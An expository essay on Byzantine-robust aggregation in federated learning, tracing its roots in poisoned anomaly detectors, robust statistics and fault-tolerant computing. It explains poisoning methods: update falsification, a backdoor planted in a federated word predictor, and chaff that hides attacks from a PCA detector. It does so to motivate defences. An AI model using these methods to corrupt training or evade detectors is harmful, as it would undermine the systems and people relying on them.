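# From robust estimators in anomaly detectors to Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning

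## How federated learning combines updates, and how one client can spoil the average

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client computes a correction to the model from its own data and sends only that correction to a central server, which averages the corrections and applies the result. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and gave next-word suggestion on phone keyboards as one example. What people type is the best training data for this task, but it includes their messages and passwords. Google has since used the method for next-word prediction and suggested replies on Android, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward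 provably private learning from federated data*). Other groups have used it to train models on hospital records and banks' payment data.

Because the data stays with the clients, the server cannot check how a client arrived at its update, and a malicious client can send a false one. The ordinary average gives no protection against this. Since 2017, researchers have proposed replacements for the average, many of which use ideas that statisticians and designers of fault-tolerant computers worked out decades earlier.

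### What a client sends

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Neural networks have a great many. Two that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had 199,210 and 1,663,370, and Google's keyboard models now have up to 10 million. We write d for the number of parameters and θ for the list, or vector, that holds them. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a set of examples, for instance how poorly it predicts the words people typed next. Training changes θ to reduce the loss.

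The gradient shows which way to change it. It is a vector of d numbers, one for each parameter, and each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small step against the gradient g therefore lowers the loss:

new θ = θ − γg

The learning rate γ sets the length of the step. If a model has one parameter, the gradient is 1.1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the parameter goes down by 0.11. If somebody reported the gradient as −1.1, the parameter would go up by the same amount and the loss would rise.

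Plain gradient descent computes the gradient g from every example before each step, which is slow on large data sets. Stochastic gradient descent instead uses one randomly drawn example or a small batch, which gives a noisy estimate of the gradient that is correct on average. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) dates the method to the 1950s. Two honest computers that draw different batches will report different gradients for the same model, so disagreement alone doesn't indicate a fault.

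Federated training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a round into five steps. First, the server selects some clients, typically phones that are idle, plugged in and on wi-fi. The selected clients download the current parameters and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own examples to compute an update. The server collects the updates and combines them. Finally, it changes the shared model by the combined amount, and the next round starts from the updated model.

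Daly and colleagues report that Google's earlier keyboard system trained a Japanese language model in 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. About 8.5 million different phones contributed, each taking part in little more than two rounds on average, so the server had almost no history by which to judge any one of them.

A client update is the vector of d numbers that a client sends to the server in one round. It may be a gradient or a change in the parameters (the server subtracts the one and adds the other). An aggregation rule is the function by which the server turns n client updates into a single vector. The standard rule is a weighted average. If client i sends uᵢ and holds Nᵢ examples, the server computes

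(N₁u₁ + … + Nₙuₙ) / (N₁ + … + Nₙ)

When every client holds the same number N of examples, the weighted average is the ordinary mean. The weights are justified because the weighted average equals the gradient the server would have computed from all the clients' examples pooled, if each update is the gradient over all of a client's examples.

In McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, federated averaging, each client takes many small steps on its own data before it reports, because phones compute quickly but upload slowly. Its update is the total change in its parameters. In their experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not always produce a good model. The same team trained two digit-reading networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks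 had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging ensures a common starting point by having every client in a round start from the shared model.

### Clients that share a data set and clients that keep their own

Engineers were dividing training among machines long before federated learning. In ordinary distributed training, the clients are computers in one data centre, perhaps a thousand at most, and each can read any part of the data. The operator can shuffle the examples so that every machine draws from the same pool. Honest gradients then differ only by chance, and larger batches make the differences smaller. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) assumed this of the honest machines in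 *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the preprint that introduced the aggregation rule Krum.

Federated clients keep their own data. One person's messages are not a fair sample of everybody's, and some people type far more than others, so an honest client with unusual habits may send an unusual update. The data-centre assumption hides this difficulty. A data-centre operator can also check machines by giving two of them the same examples and comparing their answers. Avent and colleagues note that defences of this kind generally need a server that can read or shuffle the data, and a federated server can do neither.

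Some systems also hide the individual updates through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only their sum. This protects privacy, because an update can reveal a good deal about the client's training examples. But as Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, it also prevents the server from spotting an anomalous update and tracing it to its sender. An aggregation rule that compares updates with one another requires access to each one, so it cannot simply be combined with secure aggregation.

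### Two entry points for poisoning

Poisoning is an attack on a model during its training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two forms by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training examples and might mislabel them. The client's software then runs correctly on corrupted data. In update poisoning, which NIST calls model poisoning, the attacker controls the client itself and alters the vector it sends.

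Data poisoning is a special case of update poisoning, as Avent and colleagues observe, because false examples work by changing the client's update. But not every attack on updates can be carried out by falsifying data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) identifies two restrictions on an attacker who only falsifies data. If the loss function has a limited slope, every gradient computed from it has a limited length, however false the examples. The attacker must also choose the examples before training begins, whereas a client that writes its own updates can adapt to what it observes.

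In practice, participants who alter their updates can do much more damage than those who can only falsify their data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word predictor with 80,000 participants and tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that made the model complete certain sentences with a word of the attacker's choosing. Making the backdoor work half the time took eight participants who altered their updates, compared with 400 who could only falsify their data. This compares only two particular attacks, though, and the theoretical results are more mixed. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) proved that for a broad class of loss functions, the unavoidable training error is of the same order whether attackers control their updates or only their data. However, Boudou and colleagues proved that for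 one leading aggregation rule, with at least a third of the clients malicious, control of the updates weakens the guarantees on examples outside the training set more than control of the data does.

How a malicious client can attack depends on how the operator builds the system. Daly and colleagues describe Google's newest version, in which phones upload encrypted examples instead of gradients. A publicly inspectable program then trains the model on those examples inside protected hardware on the server. A malicious phone can presumably still upload false examples, but it no longer sends an update that it could falsify.

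Poisoning is older than federated learning, with Vassilev and colleagues dating the first known attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Anomaly detectors also became targets. These programs store a description of normal behaviour, such as the usual traffic on a network, and raise an alarm when a new observation departs too far from it. A very simple detector stores the mean of past observations and flags anything beyond a set distance from it.

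The builders of an anomaly detector usually estimate its description of normal behaviour from records of the system in operation, and they update the estimate from time to time because normal behaviour drifts. Detectors that guard industrial plants work this way, and Vassilev and colleagues explain how an attacker can exploit it. While the operator is collecting new training data, the attacker feeds in readings that resemble those of corrupted sensors. The retrained detector then treats such readings as normal, so the real attack raises no alarm. The simple detector and the federated server are vulnerable for the same reason, which is that both compute a mean from numbers that an attacker helped to supply.

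### Why no weighted average tolerates one Byzantine client

Most work on aggregation rules assumes the stronger attacker, who controls updates. A Byzantine client can send anything, knows what the other clients send, and can collude with other malicious clients. Of the n clients, f are Byzantine.

Suppose the server combines the updates with fixed weights λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them zero, so that its output is

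λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Let client n be Byzantine, and let U be any vector that it would like the server to produce. It sends

uₙ = (U − λ₁u₁ − … − λₙ₋₁uₙ₋₁) / λₙ

The server multiplies the malicious client's update by λₙ, which leaves U minus the weighted sum of the honest updates. It then adds the honest updates with the same weights, so the two sums cancel and the output is exactly U.

This is Lemma 1 of Blanchard and colleagues' preprint, and it covers every weighted average. Adding clients does not help. With equal weights of 1/n, the Byzantine client can make the average equal U by sending nU minus the sum of the other updates, so it only has to send larger numbers as n grows. Weighting clients by how much data they hold does not help either, since a client with a small weight can compensate in the same way. The server could set the Byzantine client's weight, λₙ, to zero, but Blanchard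 and colleagues remark that it would have to know which client is Byzantine.

No real client knows what all the others are sending, but a client can wreck the model without that knowledge. It needs the weighted sum of the honest updates only to make the output exactly equal its target U, and if it has to guess that sum, the output misses U by exactly the error in the guess. If it simply shifts its own update by some amount, the output shifts by λₙ times that amount, and nothing limits the shift. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, also published in 2017, observed that a single Byzantine failure can completely skew the average gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) already treated the point as well known.

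A small example makes the arithmetic concrete. Let the model have one parameter, so that d = 1, and let seven clients of equal weight send

0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 10, 10

The last two are malicious, so n = 7 and f = 2. The five honest updates add up to 5.6, with a mean of 1.12. All seven add up to 25.6, with a mean of about 3.66. If the updates are gradients, the model still moves in the right direction, but more than three times as far as it should. The error, about 2.54, is f/n times the gap between the malicious and honest means, or 2/7 × 8.88. It grows in proportion to that gap, so two values of 100 would have brought the average to about 29.4. The attackers can just as easily reverse the model's direction by each sending −6.3, which makes the average −1.

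Most people would discard the two tens from these seven numbers, and even the middle value, 1.2, is a far better summary than the mean. But a server needs a procedure fixed in advance that works on vectors with millions of entries. Honest clients send differing vectors, and attackers may know the procedure and need not send anything as conspicuous as a ten. The procedure must also let the server learn from the honest clients. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* gives the example of a server that always outputs zero, which learns nothing even though no Byzantine client can affect it.

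The server needs a rule whose output stays close to the mean of the honest updates even when f of the n updates are arbitrary and nobody knows which. Statisticians and builders of anomaly detectors had looked for such rules long before 2017 and had learned how some of them fail. How much of that work did the designers of federated aggregation rules adopt, and did they know about the failures when they did?

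## Robust estimators in poisoned anomaly detectors, 2006 to 2012

Security researchers began to study poisoned anomaly detectors about a decade before the first robust aggregation rules for federated learning. Much of the early work came from the University of California, Berkeley, where Blaine Nelson had helped build a program that detected email viruses by looking for departures from a user's normal behaviour. Nelson (2010) recalls in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that the team never considered that the training data might contain malicious examples. That oversight led to a series of studies of how attackers can mislead a detector while it learns. In the most detailed study, researchers examined a detector for large computer networks and defended it with a method taken directly from robust statistics.

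### The PCA detector

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot published the detector in 2004. It monitors a backbone network, the long-distance lines between a provider's hubs, for sudden surges such as denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The operator wants to know the size of every flow, the traffic that enters at one hub and leaves at another, but can easily measure only the total on each link. Each link carries many flows, so a surge in one of them is hard to see.

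The Berkeley group tested the detector on records from Abilene, a research backbone in the United States with 12 hubs and 144 flows. Every five minutes the network recorded the traffic on 54 links, counting each direction separately and including the connections into and out of each hub. Each measurement is therefore a vector x of 54 numbers, and a week of records contains 2,016 measurements.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions in which such vectors vary. The detector first computes the mean m of the week's measurements and subtracts it from each one. It then finds the direction v₁, a vector of length 1, along which the data have the largest variance. The second direction, v₂, has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to v₁, and so on. Four directions captured most of the variance in Abilene's traffic, because a few large flows dominate the links.

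When a new measurement x arrives, the detector subtracts everything that the four directions can account for. What remains is the residual:

r = (x − m) − [v₁·(x − m)]v₁ − … − [v₄·(x − m)]v₄

Here v₁·(x − m) is the distance of x from the mean along v₁. The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of r exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold from the residuals of the training week, assuming they follow a normal distribution. The operator retrains the detector every week.

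A deviation of any size along one of the four main directions leaves no residual. The detector treats large variation in those directions as normal. An attacker can therefore hide a planned attack by making it look like ordinary variation.

### How added traffic turns the main directions

Suppose a network has two links, A and B, whose traffic varies independently, with a variance of 9 on A and 1 on B. If the detector keeps one main direction, that direction is A. An attack that adds 10 units to B leaves a residual of about 10, while ordinary residuals are around 1, so the alarm goes off.

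The attacker now spends the training week adding either nothing or 8 units to B, at random and equally often. This extra traffic, which the Berkeley group called chaff, has a variance of 16, so the variance on B rises to 17. B becomes the retrained detector's main direction. The same attack on B now leaves no residual, and the threshold is also looser because it reflects the larger ordinary variation on A. In a real network, where traffic on different links is correlated, chaff usually rotates the main directions by less than a right angle.

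Chaff works better if the attacker can see the current traffic. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, so chaff that rises and falls with the existing traffic adds more variance than random chaff of the same size. In the example, chaff perfectly correlated with the traffic on B would raise that traffic's variance to 25 instead of 17.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) measured the effect on the Abilene records. They simulated an attacker who controlled one hub and added chaff to a single flow throughout a training week, then launched a denial-of-service attack along the same flow the following week. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. It missed twice as many when the chaff raised average traffic on the poisoned links by 4%, and 24% of attacks when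 the chaff raised it by 10%. Keeping more than four main directions did not help.

The group repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2009. It trained the detector on one week of traffic from August 2004 and tested it on the next, choosing two weeks in which the clean detector did especially well. Each simulated attack was a surge of fixed size in one of the 144 flows during one of the 2,016 time slots, and the group tested every combination, about 290,000 in all. Nelson reports that an attacker who saw only the traffic entering at the compromised hub, and added chaff when it was above average, raised the miss rate from 3.67% to 28% with 10% more traffic. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised it to 38% with the same increase, and to over 90% with an increase of about 30%. No real attacker has that knowledge, and a 30% increase might itself attract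 attention.

Lowering the detector's threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. With 20% more traffic, the detector was close to guessing at every threshold, so the threshold was not the main problem. The absolute miss rates depend on the size of the simulated surge, which was the same for large and small flows, so comparing clean and poisoned training is more informative than any single rate.

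The clean detector also had blind spots. For 99% of the flows, each unit of attack traffic typically lengthened the residual by at least one unit, but two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles were so closely aligned with the main directions that a large attack on either could pass unnoticed. Chaff let an attacker create a similar blind spot on a flow of its choice. Using a simplified mathematical model, Nelson's group found that the best place to put the chaff was the target flow itself, not one of the large flows that already dominated the data.

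### ANTIDOTE and the median absolute deviation

PCA's sensitivity to unusual data was already known. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007), Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had concluded that the detector was hard to tune and needed more robust techniques, but they did not consider an attacker. The Berkeley group turned to robust statistics for a replacement, and Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues published the result in *Antidote* (2009).

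Variance is sensitive to outliers because it squares each value's distance from the mean. The median absolute deviation (MAD) avoids both the squaring and the mean:

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median of all x|

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a value from the median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

Among the seven client updates from the previous section, the five honest ones (0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5) have a standard deviation of 0.26 and a MAD of 0.1. Adding the two malicious values of 10 raises the standard deviation to 4.3, but the MAD only to 0.3. If the attackers send 100 instead, the standard deviation rises to 48 and the MAD stays at 0.3. The MAD remains bounded as long as more than half of the values are honest, a breakdown point of one half, which is the highest such an estimator can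 have.

ANTIDOTE keeps the structure of the PCA detector but changes its estimators. It replaces the mean with the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements. It then looks for the directions along which the data have the largest MAD, instead of the largest variance. There is no efficient exact method for finding these directions, so ANTIDOTE uses an approximate search that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. The search combines the best direction so far with each coordinate axis, trying angles on an increasingly fine grid. After finding one direction, it removes that component from the data and starts again.

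ANTIDOTE also changes the alarm threshold. Real residuals included more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, and the old formula badly underestimated their spread around the robust directions, so it would have raised far too many false alarms. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and estimates its centre and width from the median and MAD of the squared residuals. A few poisoned measurements therefore cannot raise the threshold very far.

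According to Nelson, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many attacks as the original detector for any given amount of chaff when the attacker saw only one hub. When chaff added 10% to the traffic, ANTIDOTE would miss roughly one attack in seven, instead of more than one in four. Its balance between detection and false alarms stayed close to ideal at that level. ANTIDOTE did slightly worse than the original detector on clean data, but it did better when chaff added just 5% to the traffic.

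This is a substantial improvement, though the test favoured ANTIDOTE in one respect. The chaff that worked best against the original detector had the least effect on ANTIDOTE, because the group had designed that chaff to exploit variance. Nelson left open whether chaff designed against ANTIDOTE would do better. Random chaff, the crudest kind, was as effective against ANTIDOTE as against the original detector, for a reason that matters for federated learning. It shifted roughly half of all measurements by the same amount, which left the median without a clear majority of clean data. Even so, random chaff did much less harm than the better-informed kinds had done to the original detector.

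### Discarding suspect training data

ANTIDOTE leaves the poison in the data and limits its influence. In 2008, *Casting out Demons*, by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, tried instead to find the poison and remove it before training. Their method, sanitization, was for detectors that inspect the contents of network packets, the small units in which computers send data. It relies on the observation that a particular attack usually appears for only a short time, whereas normal traffic recurs.

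They split 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small detector on each, giving 100 detectors. These then voted on every packet in a further 100 hours of traffic. If more than a set share V of them classified a packet as abnormal, the method discarded it. An attack that appeared in a few slices would have affected only the detectors trained on those slices, and the others would outvote them. The team trained the final detector on the remaining packets and tested it on another 100 hours of traffic.

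They applied the method to two existing detectors on three servers. Before sanitization, Anagram detected none of the attack packets because it had learned to accept similar attacks in its training data. Afterward, it detected all of them on all three servers. The detection rate of the other detector, Payl, rose from 0% to 77% on one server, from 40% to 61% on another and from 64% to 87% on the third. The test traffic contained only 250 attack packets, all from attacks on the same forum software, so Anagram's perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would detect other attacks. In a separate experiment, the team added several well-known worms to the traffic, and the sanitized detectors caught those as well.

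### Masking and swamping

Discarding outliers requires a test to identify them, and bad data can distort that test. Statisticians call the resulting error masking when the test misses bad points because they distort it or make one another look normal, and swamping when it flags good points.

GraphPad's *Masking in outlier detection* describes how a second obvious outlier prevents Grubbs' test, a standard check for an outlier, from finding the first. The test divides the distance between the most extreme value and the mean by the standard deviation. Suppose one client is malicious and the updates are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 10. The mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 3.63, so the ratio is 2.04. That is above 1.89, the usual limit for six values, so the test flags the 10. A second 10 lowers the ratio to 1.46, below the limit of 2.02 for seven values, and the test flags neither.

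Sending larger numbers would not expose the two attackers. Even if both sent a million, the ratio would remain about 1.46, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to their distance from the mean. Replacing the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the scaled MAD solves the problem in this case, because each attacker's value of ten then lies about 20 scaled MADs from the median.

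Masking also affects tests on vectors. A common test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean relative to the data's spread in that direction. *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection* warns that a few outliers can mask themselves by distorting these distances. The poisoned PCA detector fails in much the same way, because the chaff inflates the spread in the direction of the later attack.

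Swamping can occur in a simple detector that flags any value more than 2.5 from the mean. With only the five honest updates, it flags nothing. Adding the two tens moves the mean to 3.66, and the detector then flags 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1 along with the tens. Discarding every flagged value would remove three of the five honest updates.

Swamping can occur without an attacker. *Outlier Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from the UEF School of Computing, notes that normal points can trigger false alarms when they become more scattered. Federated clients with very different data produce similarly scattered updates.

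### Four weaknesses on record by 2012

Poisoned training data can escape outlier tests by staying within the normal range. Nelson had analysed a detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its training data and adds only points inside the sphere to that data. An attacker can still move the centre by placing points just inside the edge. If the detector has 99 training points, one such addition moves the centre by about a hundredth of the radius.

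A second study, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, supports the point less directly. They attacked a program that learns a boundary between two classes of examples. They took an ordinary example with the wrong label and moved it, within a fixed box around the data, to where it would cause the most errors. A single added point could noticeably reduce accuracy. The experiment shows that limiting the size of poison does not make it harmless, but because the box was much wider than the data, it does not show that the poison would have looked normal.

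Slow drift was the next known weakness. The sphere moves with its centre, so an attacker can push it again from the new edge. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) found that poisoning the PCA detector gradually over several weeks required much less chaff.

Several defences also require the operator to guess the share of bad data. In the voting scheme of Cretu and colleagues, if a share p of the small detectors learned from slices containing a certain attack, those detectors accept the attack and at best the remaining 1 − p reject it. The scheme discards the attack only if 1 − p is greater than V, so the operator needs some idea of p to choose V. The team tested a badly wrong guess by planting one attack packet in every slice and in the data for the final detector. Detection fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. In the follow-up *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via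 Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues listed the expected proportion of outliers among the inputs operators might have to supply by hand, and tried to automate the choice. The same difficulty arises in federated learning when the server's aggregation rule requires a value for f, the number of malicious clients.

The last weakness is the loss of unusual but honest data. To deal with an attack that fills one site's training data, Cretu and colleagues had the three servers exchange descriptions of the traffic each had flagged as abnormal. Each server then deleted matching patterns from its own description of normal traffic. Detection at the poisoned servers rose from around 50% to 100%, but false alarms also rose, from 0.10% to 0.24% of packets on one server and from 0.27% to 0.71% on another, because the deletion also removed honest content that was common on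 one server but rare on another. A more careful method, which rechecked the training packets and retrained the detector, avoided the extra false alarms but took 11 to 33 minutes instead of less than half a minute.

The exchange also let a malicious participant label other sites' legitimate traffic as abnormal and have them delete it. Cretu and colleagues left this problem to future work and suggested "Byzantine robustness" as one possible remedy.

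## Contaminated samples and Byzantine machines: two models that merged around 2017

In 2008, Cretu and colleagues suggested "Byzantine robustness", an idea from the design of fault-tolerant computers. ANTIDOTE, published a year later, took its median and MAD from statistics. Researchers in both fields had studied how to get a sound result when a minority of the inputs can be anything, but they considered different failures and defined a sound result differently. Most papers on aggregation rules since 2017 combine the two approaches.

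### Huber's contaminated sample

The statistician Peter Huber set out his model in "Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter" (1964). He assumed that every observation comes independently from the distribution

P = (1 − ε)G + εH

G is the distribution the statistician assumes, such as a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and H can be any distribution. Each observation comes from H with probability ε, and the observations from H are not labeled. The model can describe both gross measurement errors and data planted by an adversary. Huber later wrote that typical good data in the physical sciences fit the model with ε between 0.01 and 0.1.

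Contamination causes an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose G is normal with a standard deviation of 1, ε is 0.1, and H puts all its values far to the right. The median of P is then the point with 0.5/0.9, or about 56%, of G below it, which is 0.14 standard deviations above the true centre. Even with a million observations, the estimate will still be off by about 0.14. Lecture notes from the University of Washington state more generally that under worst-case corruption a statistician cannot hope to recover all the information and has to decide which quantities to recover and how closely.

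In Huber's model, the number of bad values is random, about εn in a sample of n, and the bad values cannot depend on the good ones. Later work dropped both restrictions. In the stronger version, often called strong contamination, an adversary inspects a sample of n good values, then replaces any εn of them with whatever values it likes.

An adversary gains an advantage from choosing which values to replace. Take the five honest updates from the earlier example, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, whose median is 1.1, and let the adversary replace one of them with 10. Replacing 0.8, 1.0 or 1.1 raises the median to 1.2, but replacing 1.2 or 1.5 doesn't change it. An adversary that picks at random therefore fails to move the median two times in five, while one that sees the values first can always move it.

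Statisticians wanted more from an estimator than resistance to bad data. Lecture slides by Po-Ling Loh take three requirements from a textbook by Hampel and colleagues: an estimator should be nearly as accurate as possible when the data are clean, change little when the data deviate slightly from the model, and avoid catastrophe when they deviate more. Reviewers of the Krum paper raised the first requirement, called efficiency, in 2017.

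### Byzantine failures

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease introduced the other model in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (1982). Several divisions of an army surround a city, and their generals can communicate only by messenger. A commander orders the others to attack or retreat, but some generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All the loyal generals must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the commander's order.

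Three generals, one of them a traitor, cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports hearing "retreat". Either the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. Lamport and colleagues proved that when generals can misreport what they heard, tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals in all.

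The generals stand for computers, and a traitor stands for a broken component that sends conflicting information to different parts of a system. A component with a Byzantine failure can behave in any way, including stopping, sending wrong values, or sending different values to different recipients. The model contains no probabilities and restricts only the number of components that fail, which is at most f.

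| Model | What the bad values can depend on | When the adversary acts | What the honest side wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's contamination | Nothing in the sample | Once | An accurate estimate |
| Strong contamination | The whole sample | Once | An accurate estimate |
| Byzantine machines | Everything, including earlier messages | In every round of messages | Agreement among honest machines |
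| Byzantine clients | Everything, including the other clients' updates | In every round of training | A step that reduces the loss |

At least 3f + 1 generals are required because a traitor can tell different generals different things. A federated client sends one vector to one server, so it cannot do this, and a server that uses a median needs only the statisticians' threshold of an honest majority (n > 2f). The server must be reliable, which Blanchard and colleagues assumed in the Krum preprint. They noted that an operator worried about the server could protect it with classical fault-tolerance techniques.

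Agreement is also a different aim from accuracy. The loyal generals solve their problem if they all attack, even if the attack fails. A server, however, needs to get close to the correct gradient, even though every honest client reports it with some noise.

Within a single round, Byzantine clients are slightly weaker than the adversary of strong contamination. They see the n − f honest updates before choosing their own f, but they can't look at everyone's update and then decide whose to replace. A guarantee against strong contamination therefore covers one round of training, but it doesn't automatically extend to many rounds. The attackers can influence the server's output, which changes θ, and so influence the gradients that honest clients compute in the next round. Blanchard and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that honest clients draw fresh examples in every round, which isn't true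 of clients that reuse stored examples.

### Approximate agreement and its trimming rule

Computers that hold slightly different numbers, such as clock readings, often don't need to agree exactly. In "Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults" (1986), Danny Dolev, Nancy Lynch and colleagues required only that the honest machines end with numbers close to one another and within the range of the honest starting values. In each round, every machine sends its number to all the others. It then sorts the n numbers it receives, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the smallest remaining number and every f-th one after it.

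The trimming works because at most f of the numbers are false. If a false number is larger than every number from an honest machine, at most f − 1 others are larger still, so it is among the f largest and the machine drops it. The same holds at the lower end. Every remaining number therefore lies between two numbers from honest machines.

Suppose three honest machines hold 10, 12 and 14, and a fourth, Byzantine machine sends 0 to the first, 12 to the second and 100 to the third. With f = 1, each honest machine drops the lowest and highest of the four numbers it has and averages the other two. The first averages 10 and 12, the second 12 and 12, and the third 12 and 14, so their new values are 11, 12 and 13. The range of the honest values shrinks from 4 to 2 despite the conflicting messages. As long as n > 3f, every round at least halves this range.

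With f = 2, trimming the seven client updates 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 10 and 10 leaves 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5. Their average is 1.27, compared with an honest mean of 1.12 and a plain average of 3.66. Averaging all the remaining values gives what statisticians call the trimmed mean, so fault-tolerant computing had its own version of a robust estimator three decades before federated learning. But Dolev and colleagues needed only a result inside the honest range, here 0.8 to 1.5, while statisticians were concerned with how close the result came to the honest mean.

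### Why the many-dimensional version was no use for learning

A client update is a vector, and trimming each coordinate separately can produce a result unlike anything the honest clients sent. Three honest clients might send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each coordinate is 0, so the combined vector is (0, 0, 0). This vector lies outside the triangle formed by the three updates, and using it as the gradient would stop training.

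Researchers in distributed computing wanted a stronger guarantee. When robots have to agree on a meeting place, it should lie in the convex hull of the honest robots' positions, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy published a method for this in 2013 under the name multidimensional approximate agreement.

The method uses a safe area, which is the region shared by the convex hulls of all subsets of n − f of the n vectors. One of these subsets leaves out exactly the Byzantine vectors, so the safe area must lie within the hull of the honest ones. In one dimension, the safe area is the range left after Dolev's trimming, which is 1.1 to 1.5 for the seven updates above.

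With more dimensions, the safe area can be empty. Three points in a plane form a triangle, and removing any one leaves the opposite side. The three sides have no point in common, so three clients cannot tolerate even one failure in two dimensions. In general, the safe area is certain to be nonempty only if n is greater than (d + 1)f. McMahan and colleagues' smaller digit-recognition network had 199,210 parameters, so tolerating a single Byzantine client would take at least 199,212 clients. By comparison, Google's Japanese keyboard model used 6,500 phones per round.

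Computing the safe area is just as impractical. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of nᵈ operations. With 1,000 clients, nᵈ is a billion for three parameters and 10³⁰ for ten. Krum takes on the order of n²(d + log n) operations, which is roughly 20 million for 1,000 clients and ten parameters and grows only linearly with d when there are many parameters. Blanchard and colleagues also objected that the earlier methods restrict the possible vectors so that at least f + 1 honest machines propose the same one. In distributed training, this would require several machines to repeat the same work.

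Mendes and Herlihy did not design their method for such problems. In the lecture slides *Robust Distributed Learning*, El Mhamdi points out that they treated d as a constant, which is reasonable for robots meeting in two or three dimensions. Machine-learning models can have 10¹⁰ parameters, and d is typically larger than n.

Even with a faster algorithm, agreement within the safe area can produce a point that lies inside the honest hull but summarizes the honest updates poorly. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) compared such methods with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors (ANTIDOTE called it the spatial median). It proved that neither safe-area agreement nor Krum gives a bounded approximation of the geometric median.

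### Steps toward a common model, 2014 to 2018

Jiashi Feng, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor approached the problem from the statistical side. Their "Distributed Robust Learning" (2014) divides a contaminated data set among several machines, runs a robust learning method on each, and combines the resulting models with a geometric median. Suppose the method breaks down on a machine when a share λ of its data is bad. To corrupt the median, an attacker must then spoil about half of the machines, which means corrupting about λ/2 of all the data. If the server simply averages the models, spoiling one of the n machines is enough, and that requires corrupting only λ/n of the data. Feng and colleagues thus applied the statisticians' breakdown point to whole machines. But each machine sends its model only once, after it has finished learning, so an attacker cannot respond to earlier rounds.

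Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya started from distributed computing. In their 2016 work on fault-tolerant optimisation, machines exchange information repeatedly and use trimming to limit the influence of Byzantine machines. The Krum preprint calls one of their papers an important step towards Byzantine-tolerant machine learning, but notes that it covers only models with a single parameter. Another of their papers handles several dimensions by repeated approximate agreement, but it assumes a finite list of possible states of the world, whereas neural network parameters can take any value.

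Blanchard and colleagues released their preprint in March 2017. They took the failure model from Lamport and colleagues, and cited Lynch's textbook *Distributed Algorithms* for the assumption that attackers have full knowledge and can collude. Krum's server treats a missing update as a vector of zeros, just as Lamport's generals treat a missing message as an order to retreat. Blanchard and colleagues also used a proof from the theory of stochastic gradient descent that training converges if its steps point, on average, in roughly the right direction. They required an aggregation rule to meet this condition instead of requiring agreement.

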